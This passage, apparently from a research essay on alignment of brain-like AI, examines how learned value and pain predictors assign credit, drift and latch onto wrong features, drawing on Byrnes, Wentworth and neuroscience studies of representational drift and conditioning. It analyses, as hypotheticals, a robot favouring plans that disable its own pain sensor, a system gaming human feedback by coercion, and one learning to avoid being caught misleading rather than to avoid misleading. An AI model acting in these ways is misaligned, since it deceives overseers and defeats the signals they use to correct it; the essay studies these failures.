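That is true, but "better" here means better at forecasting the signal, and the replacement can be very slow. Suppose the weight on "stove on" is 1 and the weight on "hot handle" is 0 when the first oven burn happens. The forecast is 0 and the error is 1, so the weight on "hot handle" rises to 0.25. The forecast for the next stove burn is then 1.25, which is 0.25 too high, and over the next several stove burns the rule lowers both weights equally, to 0.875 and 0.125. Each oven burn shifts an eighth of the remaining weight in this way, so halving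 the weight on "stove on" takes between five and six oven burns. If only one burn in a hundred comes from the oven, that means more than 500 burns, or over 40 years for a robot that injures itself once a month.

### The active thought gets the credit

Rescorla and Wagner's rule applies to the cues that are present, but a world model may hold many ideas and use only a few at any moment. As a first approximation, Byrnes assigns the credit to whatever thought is active. He imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's TV show, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention has to move to the punch before the heads update, or he would later expect back pain whenever he thought about the show. He believes brains usually get this order right, though a slight false association may remain.

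The robot's world model could therefore contain a feature that describes the cause of a burn exactly, but it would get no credit if the robot was thinking about something else. The length of time over which a head assigns credit matters too. People who feel nauseous can develop an aversion to whatever they tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes explains this with evidence that taste neurons stay flagged for several hours after they fire, so they can still get credit.

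Designers could also limit which features a head reads. Byrnes suggests that brains may do this, for example by giving the nausea predictor information about tastes but not about sights and sounds. A pain head that read only touch and temperature features couldn't learn to rely on the stove's indicator light, but it would also miss every visible warning. Limiting a head's inputs is one of the few ways to favour the intended referent before any corrections arrive. It would be hard to do precisely, though, because the features of a learned world model aren't labelled.

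### A richer world model can help and then harm

The infrared camera gave the robot's pain head a better feature to use. With more learning, the head could switch to a feature for actual damage to the hand, whether from a stove, an oven, a blade or anything else. If people read the head's output as a forecast of damage, they want it to use this feature.

A robot that keeps learning may come to model its own sensors. Its world model then has a feature for "the sensor will fire", which predicts the signal better than damage does. Suppose that in 1,000 hard contacts, damage and the signal agree 980 times. In another 15, the hand is damaged but a dead sensor produces no signal, and in the last 5, a faulty sensor fires although the hand is undamaged. Training scores the head against the signal, so a head that tracks damage makes 20 errors and one that tracks the sensor makes none. Measured against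 actual damage, the sensor-tracking head makes 20 errors, 15 of which are injuries it fails to predict.

The head can switch only if the world model represents the sensor separately from the damage and the head can read that feature. A separate representation seems likely in a robot that diagnoses its own faults, but not in a simpler one. One of Byrnes's commenters suggested a similar precaution for reward, leaving it out of the world model's inputs, but conceded that a system able to inspect its own memory could get around this. Byrnes imagines using interpretability tools to find the unwanted concept and disconnect it from the heads, but that would require some of the interpretability that the heads were supposed to replace.

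The switch to the sensor feature also requires corrections from cases where damage occurs without the signal, or the signal without damage. Until then, a head that already relies on damage keeps doing so, to people's benefit, because there is no error left for the sensor feature to learn from. By the same arithmetic as for the oven burns, 20 such exceptions reduce the weight on damage to about 7% of its original value if enough ordinary injuries fall between them. A head that learns only when the signal occurs would learn from just the 5 false alarms among them, and would keep about half of the weight on damage. The switch is therefore gradual, but continued learning only moves the head towards the sensor feature.

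If the head only feeds a display, people get a wrong reading in a few unusual cases. If it also helps to choose plans, the robot will favour plans with a low pain forecast, including disabling the sensor. The robot would then create more cases in which damage and the signal disagree.

### Updating for ever, or stopping

Byrnes treats this as one half of a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025, revised 2026). He describes brain-like AI as having two learning algorithms that run all the time. One learns how the world works, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes what the system finds good or bad, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it. Byrnes thinks designers could switch off the second, but switching off the first would make the system useless.

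If the designers keep updating the valence head, it matches the reward ever more closely, including the reward's mistakes. Byrnes's example is a system whose reward includes human feedback, and which kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback. This is usually called specification gaming. If the designers stop the updates, the head stays connected to concepts such as "human flourishing" or "helpfulness", but each of these is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the system learns. Byrnes compares this to building on shifting sand. In June 2026 he compared the two options to those of a boat that steers by a radio beacon built on jagged rocks and can either sail onto the rocks or stop steering and drift.

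One compromise is to stop training the head at the right moment, as machine-learning engineers often do before a network starts to fit the noise in its data. The robot's head would have had a good stopping point after it learned about damage and before it learned about sensors, but Byrnes doubts that such a point always exists. If people penalize a system when they notice it misleading them, he expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught is directly connected to the other person's annoyance. The system would then have the wrong concept from the first update. He adds that stopping makes the result harder to predict, because it depends on the order in which the system learned things, but he considers this minor compared with the problem of shifting concepts.

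In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes restates the dilemma in terms of labels for good and bad or honest and dishonest, and a footnote extends it to any of the Thought Assessors. Both options still seem unacceptable to him, and he says he has often rejected a plan because of one, then rejected its replacement because of the other. If forced to choose, he now leans towards continued updating, which he regards as normal for people. He also hopes to postpone some of the difficulty by having the first such systems discuss options with people instead of deploying new technology, although he thinks rigorous armchair philosophy alone could upset a system's concepts.

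### Updating only in some situations

A third option is to let a head learn only in some situations, like the detector of other people that Byrnes describes in human compassion. In his thought experiment, he can press a button that would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens, who are too far away to ever affect him. In return, his spouse would get a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself. His detector learned only from people who were present, so it doesn't learn to ignore the aliens from their absence.

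He compares this with an AI in a laboratory that breaks rules without getting caught and benefits every time. Its reward depends only on what people can see, so training makes it more willing to break rules.

In July 2026 Byrnes qualified the argument. He still thinks his account of the aliens is correct, but he no longer thinks that pausing the updates explains the kindness. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the important part is that the reward responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing updates by itself produces "things like phobias and risk aversion". Selective updating can therefore preserve a head once it exists, whether that head is good or bad.

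A selective rule could let the robot's pain head learn only after a separate test confirmed that the sensor was working. This would exclude the misleading corrections from dead and faulty sensors, so tracking the sensor would no longer have an advantage over tracking damage. But the rule only works for errors that the designers thought to test for. An honesty head would need a test for whether the person labelling a statement had been fooled, which would be much harder to build.

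### The case that capable learners share concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more hopeful that the concepts themselves will remain stable. He expects different learners to arrive at many of the same concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. An abstraction is natural partly because many parts of the world carry the same information about it. For example, light readings from across a neighbourhood rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the variable that summarizes what they share. A learner that predicts its surroundings well will probably represent that variable, whatever its architecture or history.

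If this is right, it helps with most of the problems that a changing world model causes. A world model could reorganize its features many times and still represent heat and injury, because it would always need them. The change would be closer to a rotation than to erasure, so engineers could refit the head. New concepts would also be less alien than they seem. Wentworth compares them to snow for someone who grew up in a desert and has no concept of it but could easily acquire one.

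Wentworth also suggested, in his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*, why training might select the right concept. As Byrnes summarizes it, what people want is simpler than a detailed model of how they collected the training data, so if the data has some noise, a learner might settle on the simpler concept and never fit the details.

Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is always simpler, because "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He also objects that judging a new technology means judging the world that would exist after its deployment, and the natural concepts of that world may differ from today's.

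Convergence also doesn't determine which of two natural concepts the head relies on. "The hand is damaged" and "the sensor will fire" both describe real and regular parts of the robot's world, so every capable learner might represent both. Even if the world model were perfectly stable, the head could rely on either. The convergence argument is therefore a much stronger answer to drift than to correlates.

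Some commenters on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* appeal to existing systems instead. One points out that language models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, and would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen person. This commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, which a world model can learn from text. People now deeply feel some moral ideas that hardly anyone held before the eighteenth century. Another guesses that Claude Opus 4's moral judgements are closer than most people's to those Byrnes would reach after a day's reflection.

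This objection is serious because it rests on how real systems behave. Byrnes anticipates a version of it in a footnote to the post, where he argues that strange scenarios aren't really new to a language model, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He has in mind changes as large as the difference between ancient Egypt and today. The first commenter points out that people may not pass this test either, since an ancient Egyptian would probably find modern morality bad. Byrnes concedes in reply that he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly. But he attributes the good behaviour of current models mainly to their imitation of human writing, and he expects that brain-like AI won't learn that way.

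The two sides are partly talking about different systems. A language model's answer to a moral question draws on everything it has learned, while a critic head applies a set of weights to the features active at that moment. A world model could correctly predict that a plan would hurt someone while the harm head forecast little harm, as with the robot that had read about liquid nitrogen. The commenters' evidence suggests that the necessary features will exist, but it doesn't show whether a head trained on one signal will use them.

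*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a less demanding standard, under which an AI's concepts needn't closely resemble human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. By this standard, a pain head that relied on an odd mixture of features would be acceptable if it gave high forecasts for all the injuries the robot was likely to risk. But a system that chooses its own plans also influences which inputs it meets. The essay acknowledges a related worry, that an AI with long-term goals may find a harmful strategy that its other motivations don't rule out.

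### Noticing that a concept has reached its limit

Another approach accepts that concepts will need revision and tries to manage it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this concept extrapolation, which, as Byrnes understands it, means continually refining a concept such as "human flourishing" as the world and the system's understanding of it change. Byrnes divides the task into detecting a case that the old concept doesn't settle, and deciding what to do about it. He is cautiously optimistic about detection and proposes four warning signs:

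- A head that forecasts a range of values gives an unusually wide one.
- Heads that normally agree begin to disagree in new ways.
- The valence error flips between positive and negative as the system considers different aspects of one plan.
- The world model settles on an interpretation that it would normally consider very improbable.

These signs would reveal some failures much more easily than others. Suppose the engineers train several copies of the pain head, each with a different starting weight on the new "hot handle" feature. Two copies that rely on "stove on" and start with 0.4 and −0.4 on the new feature will soon agree about stove burns. But they will forecast 0.2 and −0.2 for a hot pan from the oven, because training on stove burns can't remove all of the difference between them. Their disagreement would show that the corrections hadn't determined what the head should predict for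 a hot handle when the stove is off.

If the head is frozen and the features then rotate, its copies would probably all give the same wrong answers, because their original training fixed how they respond to sharp contact and the timer's beep. The world model wouldn't assign a low probability to a beep either. A gap between the signal and what it is meant to track is even harder to detect. If the robot plans to disable its sensor, every well-trained copy will confidently forecast no pain, which is correct as a forecast of the signal.

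Even when a warning appears, Byrnes has no good answer for what the system should do next. It could reject any plan that sets off a warning, but it might then do nothing, and its programmers would be tempted to make it less cautious until it became useful again. It could shut down and show its internal activity to people who would supply the right value, but they would have to be able to interpret that activity. Or it could be motivated to ask for clarification, as a helpful person would, but the concept of "asking for clarification" would itself have to extend to new situations, such as a drunk supervisor or a leading question.

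### Why pain is easier than human flourishing

Most of these arguments are about broad concepts, and not all of them apply equally to pain. Underdetermination applies just as much, because any head with more features than kinds of correction can rely on the wrong ones. Finders keepers does too. A pain head may even be more likely than a flourishing head to rely on a feature like "the sensor will fire", because the pain signal has a single physical cause that a capable robot could learn to represent. A flourishing head's signal would be human labels, so the equivalent feature would be something like "the person labelling this will approve".

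The dilemma about updating is much milder for pain than for flourishing. A working pain sensor can supply corrections for as long as the robot exists, so nobody has to freeze the head. Continued updating fits the head to the sensor's errors, but engineers can measure those errors by pressing on the hand, and they can repair a faulty sensor. Flourishing has no instrument to check, and its labels become less reliable in the unfamiliar situations where people most need them.

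Another of Byrnes's arguments applies only to words of approval. He thinks that when people ask whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they largely consult their own innate reactions to it, so the concept seems to them to extend easily to any case. An AI without those reactions has only its learned associations, and he expects it to make surprisingly blatant mistakes. A pain signal doesn't have this problem, because its value in a new situation is whatever the sensor produces.

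The convergence argument is also more convincing for pain than for flourishing. Almost any robot with a body would need to represent physical regularities such as heat, force and tissue damage, but people disagree about what flourishing is.

The head has these advantages when it forecasts the robot's own pain signal, but loses them when people use it to judge whether a plan will hurt someone. That judgment requires deciding whether fear or a broken promise counts as hurt, and who counts as someone. The sensors in the robot's hand can't correct a mistake about either.

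## Brain recordings: stable behaviour from changing neural activity

Recordings from animals show that many of the neurons that seem to support a learned task can change what they respond to over days and weeks, although the animal performs the task as well as before. This is called representational drift. A neuron that fires when the animal is halfway along a corridor may fire at the far end a month later, or stop responding to the corridor. The animal still finds its way, so the parts of the brain that use this activity must either work despite the changes or adjust to them.

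### A month in the same maze

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) tracked neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where white or black walls at the start showed whether to turn left or right for a reward, and they made very few mistakes. Almost every day, the researchers used a fluorescent marker to image the activity of hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what an animal sees into what it does.

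On any one day, different neurons fired at different points, and together they covered the whole maze. Over several weeks, though, the chance that a neuron still fired near its original position fell towards the level expected from shuffling the neurons at random. On a given day, the activity of about 29% of active neurons distinguished white-cue runs from black-cue runs better than chance, but only about 2% of those neurons did so on every day they appeared in the recordings.

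Differences in the mice's behaviour, such as how they ran, explained little of the change in neural activity. The researchers tested this by modelling each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the cue and the reward. A model from one day predicted activity well on neighbouring days but poorly after a few weeks. In other mice, suppressing activity in this area cut correct choices from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after training. The changing activity therefore seems to matter for the task, although the suppression may also have affected neighbouring areas.

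Most neurons that changed either lost their preference for one kind of run or gained a new one, and fewer than 5% reversed their preference. As a result, a fixed decoder that identified the kind of run became less accurate over time but stayed above chance. This failure was milder than that of the robot's frozen pain head, which ranked a harmless beep above a blade after the 60-degree rotation.

### One decoder for many days

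A choice between left and right is a single bit, so it is an easy test for a fixed decoder. Michael Rule, Adrianna Loback and colleagues set a harder test in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a 2020 reanalysis of data from four of the same mice (the fifth had too few usable neurons). For each day, they fitted linear decoders, which compute a weighted sum as a linear critic head does, to estimate the mouse's position, speed and direction of view. The position estimates were off by an average of 47 centimetres in a maze 4.5 metres long, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing.

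These decoders did worse the further the test day was from the day they were fitted to. The researchers then fitted a single decoder to all seven to ten sessions, recorded over one to two weeks. It did significantly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately, but it was still reasonably accurate, and much better than it would have been if each day's code had been unrelated.

A frozen critic head couldn't use this compromise, because the decoder had data from every day it had to cover. A head frozen on the first day would have to find the same weights without knowing how the features would change. Knowing which neurons had been informative so far would be little help, since no more than 1% of neurons were consistently among the most informative tenth.

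To see whether any drifting code would allow such a compromise, the researchers simulated random drift that degraded the daily decoders as quickly as the real drift did. The single decoder lost accuracy faster on the simulated data, so the real drift was not purely random. They also measured how closely the drift aligned with the directions in which activity already varied from run to run. The alignment averaged 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment. A decoder that works on a single day already has to cope with that variation, which may be why the drift did less damage than it could have.

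But the drift also scored 0.15 for the directions that carried information about position, about twice the level that random drift would rarely exceed. The drift was therefore not confined to directions that a readout ignores, where it would be harmless to a frozen head. The researchers concluded that it would eventually destroy any readout with fixed weights.

The journal eLife rejected the first version of *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, which lacked the comparison with random drift. The reviewers objected that the key result came from one mouse, and one called the single decoder's success "very nearly a mathematical necessity", because each neuron was active in only a small part of the task and the decoder could rely on different neurons on different days. After an appeal, the researchers extended the analysis to four mice and simulated random drift with equally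 sparse activity. The single decoder did even worse on this than on their earlier, less sparse simulation, because when only a few neurons represent a stretch of the maze, the others can't make up for changes in them. The researchers also checked whether the mice's behaviour had shifted, and found a systematic change only in one mouse's forward speed. This work answers the objections well, but the evidence still comes from four mice doing one task.

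The published version also estimates how much a readout would have to change to keep up with the changing neural activity. An error-correcting rule, essentially the one that trains the robot's pain head, kept a decoder accurate by changing its weights by about 10% a day. With random drift, the rule would have had to change them by 93% a day to do as well. A larger population reduced the change needed, and less than 4% a day was enough when the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from several mice. However, the rule could compare its estimate with the mouse's true position about five times a second, while the robot's pain head got one correction a month.

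### Following the drift without true values

Rule and O'Leary looked for a way to do without that constant supply of true values. In their simulation, each readout neuron responds to one place on a track. It uses the inputs that haven't changed to recruit replacements for those that have, through Hebbian learning. This learning starts when the neuron's firing varies less than usual and stops once the response has recovered. It transfers the old response to new inputs even if that response was wrong, so a pain head that relied on "stove on" would go on relying on it.

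Over longer periods, the loop itself introduces errors. Hebbian learning favours the places that produce the most variation in the input, so the readout neurons gradually shift towards responding to the same few places. Making the neurons compete for a fixed total of activity spreads them out again, but they can then exchange the places they respond to. Rule and O'Leary achieved long-term stability by adding feedback connections between the readout neurons. These connections store which neurons normally fire together, so when drift disturbs one neuron's response, the others pull it back towards the usual pattern. Hebbian learning then uses the corrected response as its target.

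Rule and O'Leary then matched the simulation to the drift in three of Driscoll's mice, assuming one round of repairs a day. With fixed weights, the readout stayed roughly stable for about 10 days. Hebbian and homeostatic repair extended this to a few months, and feedback to more than a year. They present these figures as a best effort, and say that a rigorous test would need new experiments.

The longest figure depends on feedback connections that don't drift. Some brain circuits may be this stable, but the simulation doesn't address how they would learn the usual pattern or update it when the world changed. If the robot moved to a kitchen where beeps did come before burns, this kind of feedback would push its heads back towards the old relationship.

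The readout also needs frequent repair. The simulation ran the repair loop each time 5 of the 100 inputs had changed, and each round covered every place on the track. With longer gaps the readout degraded faster, and the version that feeds back prediction errors became unstable once the gap reached about 25 changes. A pain head may go for weeks without responding strongly to anything, so to use this method the system would have to rehearse thoughts of injury, as a planner might when it considers and rejects dangerous options.

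Like Micou and O'Leary's decoder, the readout can't correct a rotation of the whole code. This can happen on a circular track, but not in a T-shaped maze, which lacks the track's symmetry.

### Smells that predict a shock

*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant to innate signals than a mouse's position in a maze, because it reports recordings from the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, and one of the smells was paired with an electric shock. The team first tracked 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days while presenting neutral odours. A linear classifier trained on the first day performed close to chance by the last. The activity pattern for an odour rotated by about 1.3 degrees a day, roughly half the rate in the example of the robot that hurts itself once a month. The changes accumulated rather than fluctuating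 around a fixed average.

Training the classifier on several earlier days did not make it better on later ones. Decoding later days from earlier training is a harder test than the one the single decoder passed in the parietal cortex, and a frozen head would face this harder test. The similarities between responses to different odours also changed, so the drift wasn't a simple rotation of the whole code. But a new classifier trained and tested on the same day did almost as well at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so the information was still available to a readout that kept learning.

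In the shock experiment, five mice smelled one odour together with a foot shock eight times in a single session. In tests from the next day until the end of the experiment, the mice retreated from that odour, but not from the others, into a tube that served as a burrow. This response, trained by an innate signal, persisted even though activity in the piriform cortex for the shocked odour drifted by 1.2 degrees a day. Activity for neutral odours drifted by 1.0 degrees a day, and the difference was not statistically significant.

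The mouse's fear predictor may not have followed the drift, because it may not have depended on the piriform cortex at all. The piriform gets its input from the olfactory bulb, which also connects to other areas. One reviewer of *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, a 2026 modelling paper, pointed to evidence that individual cells in the bulb send branches to specific targets outside the piriform. The bulb is also more stable than the piriform. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) found that single neurons there had relatively stable responses to odours over months. Repeated exposure to an odour does reshape the bulb's activity, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues note in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds* (2026). Still, a fear response that used the bulb directly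 would need much less repair than one that used the piriform.

Daily exposure slowed the drift, although danger didn't. Neural responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure ended, responses to the familiar odours drifted as fast as responses to the unfamiliar ones. If a world model's features behaved the same way, the features for rare dangers would drift faster than those for everyday situations, and the pain head would also get the fewest corrections about those dangers.

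### Neurons that respond to pain and threat

The most relevant long-term recordings for pain come from the basolateral amygdala. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons there with miniature microscopes mounted on the heads of freely moving mice. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. When the researchers silenced the neurons that a pinprick activated, the mice still pulled their paws away but made less effort to tend them or escape. These neurons therefore seem to matter for how unpleasant pain is, while other circuits detect it and trigger the reflex.

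Of 3,223 neurons that the researchers matched across days, 11% kept their response to painful stimuli for more than a week. If a random 24% of neurons responded each day, about 6% would respond on any two given days. By that rough comparison, the set of responding neurons was more stable than chance but still changed substantially. The researchers measured responses to pain as it happened, and neurons that predict pain could be more or less stable.

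A nerve injury changed the meaning of the group's activity much more clearly. Over the following weeks, the group's response to light touch nearly quadrupled, while the response in uninjured mice fell. The injured mice began to treat light touch as painful. Someone who had learned before the injury to read this activity as "something harmful is touching the paw" would now be wrong about light touch, although the activity still matched the animal's behaviour.

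Threat responses in the prefrontal cortex look steadier. *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* (2024) compared the activity of neurons in six mice on the first, third and ninth days of a series of intense threats. About 40% of the neurons were active on all three days. The study covered only nine days, though, and the largest changes in Driscoll's mice took several weeks.

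There is some evidence from people on taste, another innate signal. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code*, a 2025 brain-scanning study, found that decoders for taste in the insula (part of the cortex) did worse across days than within one day. Decoders for odour showed no significant drop. The taste result only just reached statistical significance, and decoding brain scans can't show what individual neurons do.

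These recordings don't support a general rule that activity becomes more stable closer to an innate signal. In the smell system, the cortex drifts more than the area that feeds it. The amygdala can't be compared with the cortex that feeds it, because Corder and colleagues did not track both in the same mice. Differences between the other studies could also come from their methods, recording lengths or how often the animals met each stimulus.

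### Whether software would drift too

An artificial world model might avoid drift if drift in the brain comes from biological wear, such as random changes in the connections between neurons. Drift would be much harder to avoid if it comes from continued learning. Existing models support both explanations.

*Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes a simulation in which each connection changes at random, in proportion to its strength. These random changes were enough to reproduce the piriform drift that Schoonover and colleagues measured. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* links the same drift to new cells that the olfactory bulb adds throughout adult life, although reviewers questioned how its model connects the bulb to the cortex. An engineer building a world model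 could leave out both mechanisms.

Haimerl and Machens (2024), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, suggest that neural activity may drift without any change in the connections between neurons. In their simulation, only the neurons' excitability changes, but because the neurons are connected, they also appear to respond to different things. One general decoder works almost perfectly throughout. On this view, decoders fail across days partly because researchers fit them too closely to a single session. The parietal results fit this idea to some extent, since a decoder trained on data from many days did fairly well. The piriform results fit it poorly, because training on more days gave no advantage on later ones.

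Other explanations attribute the drift to learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reviews several of them. Ratzon and colleagues argue that a network which keeps training after it has mastered a task slowly moves towards solutions that use fewer active neurons. Devalle and colleagues think drift may be unavoidable in any network that keeps storing memories, because new memories partly overwrite the connections that hold old ones. Eppler and colleagues combine the two kinds of cause by proposing that connections change randomly and Hebbian learning compensates for those changes. The learning explanations would also apply to a brain-like AI. Si and Qin's artificial networks drifted as they learned new tasks, and biological wear can't explain drift in an artificial network.

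Drift may also be partly predictable. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, a 2026 reanalysis that includes Driscoll's data, links drift to how neurons' activity relates to behaviour. If designers could predict which features would move, they could give the stable ones more weight in a critic head. But Driscoll's results suggest that this would put less weight on informative features. Over most of the maze, the 20 least consistent neurons were more informative about the kind of run than the 20 most consistent ones, even when the decoder had been trained up to a week earlier.

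### The same task throughout

In nearly all of these experiments, the things the researchers decoded, such as positions in a maze and odours, stayed the same over time. The parietal recordings began only after the mice's performance had levelled off. The results therefore provide evidence about readout drift, but much less about what happens when an animal comes to understand its world differently, as in Byrnes's example of a person who stops believing in heaven.

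Two of Driscoll's mice learned a third wall pattern and later a fourth during the recordings, each of which required a turn in one direction. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were more likely than a random sample to have responded to the familiar ones within the previous ten days. Activity in response to the familiar patterns changed somewhat faster within a session, but the researchers detected no increase in the rate of change from day to day.

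A critic head that read such shared features would apply its old weights to the new situation, which could help or hurt its predictions. The maze experiment can't show how well this would work, because each new pattern was another wall picture that meant left or right and so fitted easily into what the mice already knew.

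## What learned pain predictors respond to in animals and people

Schoonover's mice kept retreating from one odour while the activity in their piriform cortex drifted. Recordings like these can show that a fear lasts, but not which part of a situation the animal fears. Conditioning experiments test this directly by presenting two cues before the same shock, then presenting one of them alone to see whether the animal reacts.

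### A light that added no information

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described experiments on hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Four times in each daily session, a cue (a noise, a light or both) came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped completely.

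The last column gives the typical ratio when the light later came on by itself:

| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Noise and light, 8 shocks | 0.05 |
| Noise, 16 shocks | Noise and light, 8 shocks | 0.45 |
| Noise, 24 shocks | None | 0.44 |
| Noise, 16 shocks | Noise and light, 8 much stronger shocks | 0.14 |

Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start learned to fear the light. Rats that already feared the noise received the same eight shocks with the light on, but they reacted to the light almost exactly like rats that had never been shocked with it on. This is blocking, the effect that kept the robot's pain head relying on "stove on". The light could also block the noise.

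The rats had noticed the light. When it first joined the noise, 106 of 153 rats became less afraid than on the trial before, and only 17 became more afraid. A more sensitive test showed that they had also learned a little about it. When the light alone later came with shocks, these rats learned to fear it slightly faster than rats that had never seen it. All of that advantage came from the first of the eight trials with both cues.

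Kamin concluded that a shock causes learning only if it is surprising. On the first trial with the light, the rats' fear dipped, so the shock surprised them slightly. After that, the noise fully predicted the shock. The fourth row of the table supports this explanation, because a suddenly stronger shock is surprising again. But rats that had strong shocks in both stages had a ratio of 0.36, which did not differ significantly from ordinary blocking.

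Kamin also tried to undo the blocking. He presented the noise without shocks until the rats stopped fearing it, which left the light as the only cue that might still signal danger, but the rats did not start to fear the light. If a critic head worked the same way, training it to stop relying on one feature would not shift the weight to a better one, which would need corrections of its own.

The loudness of the noise also mattered. When Kamin paired the light with a much quieter noise from the beginning, the rats feared the light (0.03) and almost ignored the noise (0.42), much as a strongly active feature takes most of the credit in the robot's head. With stronger shocks, they feared both. Kamin concluded that the cue rats learn to fear faster blocks learning about the slower one, and that with a strong shock they learn to fear both quickly. Alternatively, even a small share of the credit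 may be enough to stop a rat pressing after a strong shock.

### Fifteen experiments without blocking

Blocking became a standard test for theories of learning, including the Rescorla-Wagner rule. But *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on rats and mice that all failed to find it.

Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, sides with Kamin. In three of the experiments, the control animals hardly reacted to the test cue, so there was no fear to block. In another ten, the first cue and the added cue were both sounds. Animals that had learned about the first sound might have reacted to the second because it was similar, which would hide any blocking. Fabian Soto had made both points in 2018. Seraganian adds that Kamin used only the first test trial, while Maes and colleagues averaged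 up to ten trials without shocks or food, during which the reactions of both groups fade and converge.

The three experiments with unresponsive controls can't count against blocking, although Maes and colleagues found that leaving them out didn't change the overall result. The argument about similar sounds is less certain, because pigeons have shown blocking between two visual cues, as Seraganian acknowledges. Maes and colleagues replied to Soto in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, where they maintain that researchers don't understand which conditions produce blocking.

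Blocking seems to depend on the conditions of training, even though many laboratories have found it in several species. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* found it in mice, but a visual cue blocked others only after prolonged training, even when the mice's reaction to it had already levelled off. An animal's reaction to a cue can therefore stop growing before the animal has finished learning what the cue predicts. Whether blocking is reliable in animals matters less for critic heads, because an artificial head trained on a shared error will show blocking as a mathematical consequence. But the failures to find blocking in animals make it less safe to assume that every predictor in a brain learns from a shared error.

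### Nausea and taste, shock and light

For some signals, the type of cue matters a great deal, unlike in Kamin's experiments, where noise and light were interchangeable. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats ill, while others got a foot shock. When the taste was later tested separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, so the team repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets. Rats avoided pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets of a particular taste after illness.

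If tastes were simply easier to learn about, the shocked rats should have avoided the taste too, but they did not. However, Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and sounds, even if they haven't learned which cues predict illness or shock. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but fade quickly.

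They then designed an experiment that ruled this explanation out. Each rat experienced either a flash of light or a sweet taste once, followed by either illness or shock. The next day, the rats that had been ill got a shock and the shocked rats became ill, so every rat had experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

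This fits Byrnes's suggestion that the brain limits which inputs its nausea predictor can use. For shock, the restriction can't be absolute, because rats have learned to avoid a taste paired with shock under very different conditions, as Domjan notes. A built-in preference of this kind often assigns credit to a plausible cause, since bad food causes more nausea than flashing lights do. It can also assign credit to the wrong cause, as in these experiments, where the sweetened water was harmless and an injection or radiation caused the illness.

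### Fear of a sound that never came with a shock

In the experiments described so far, the animals learned about the cues and the punishment at the same time. Sensory preconditioning separates the two, so it shows whether what an animal already knew can affect its reaction. *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* (2026) describes the usual three stages. Rats first hear a sound together with a harmless light. Next, they get shocks with the light alone. In the last stage, they freeze at both the light and the sound, though the sound never came with a shock. Rats that got the sound and light separately, or the light and shock separately, don't freeze at the sound, so its similarity to the light can't explain the fear.

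*Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* (2021) sets out two possible explanations for the rat's fear of the sound. The sound may remind the rat of the light, and the light of the shock. The fear predictor then needs no weight on the sound, and its response will depend on what the rat currently believes about sounds and lights. Alternatively, the light may remind the rat of the sound during the shocks, so the predictor learns a weight on the sound itself. It would keep that weight even if the rat later learned that the sound and light no longer went together.

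Wong, Westbrook and Holmes (2019), in *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories*, found evidence for the second explanation. They inhibited the perirhinal cortex, which had stored the link between sound and light, while the rats received shocks paired with the light. The rats later feared the light but not the sound. If fear of the sound came from a chain of reminders during the final test, the rats should still have feared the sound, because the region was no longer inhibited by then.

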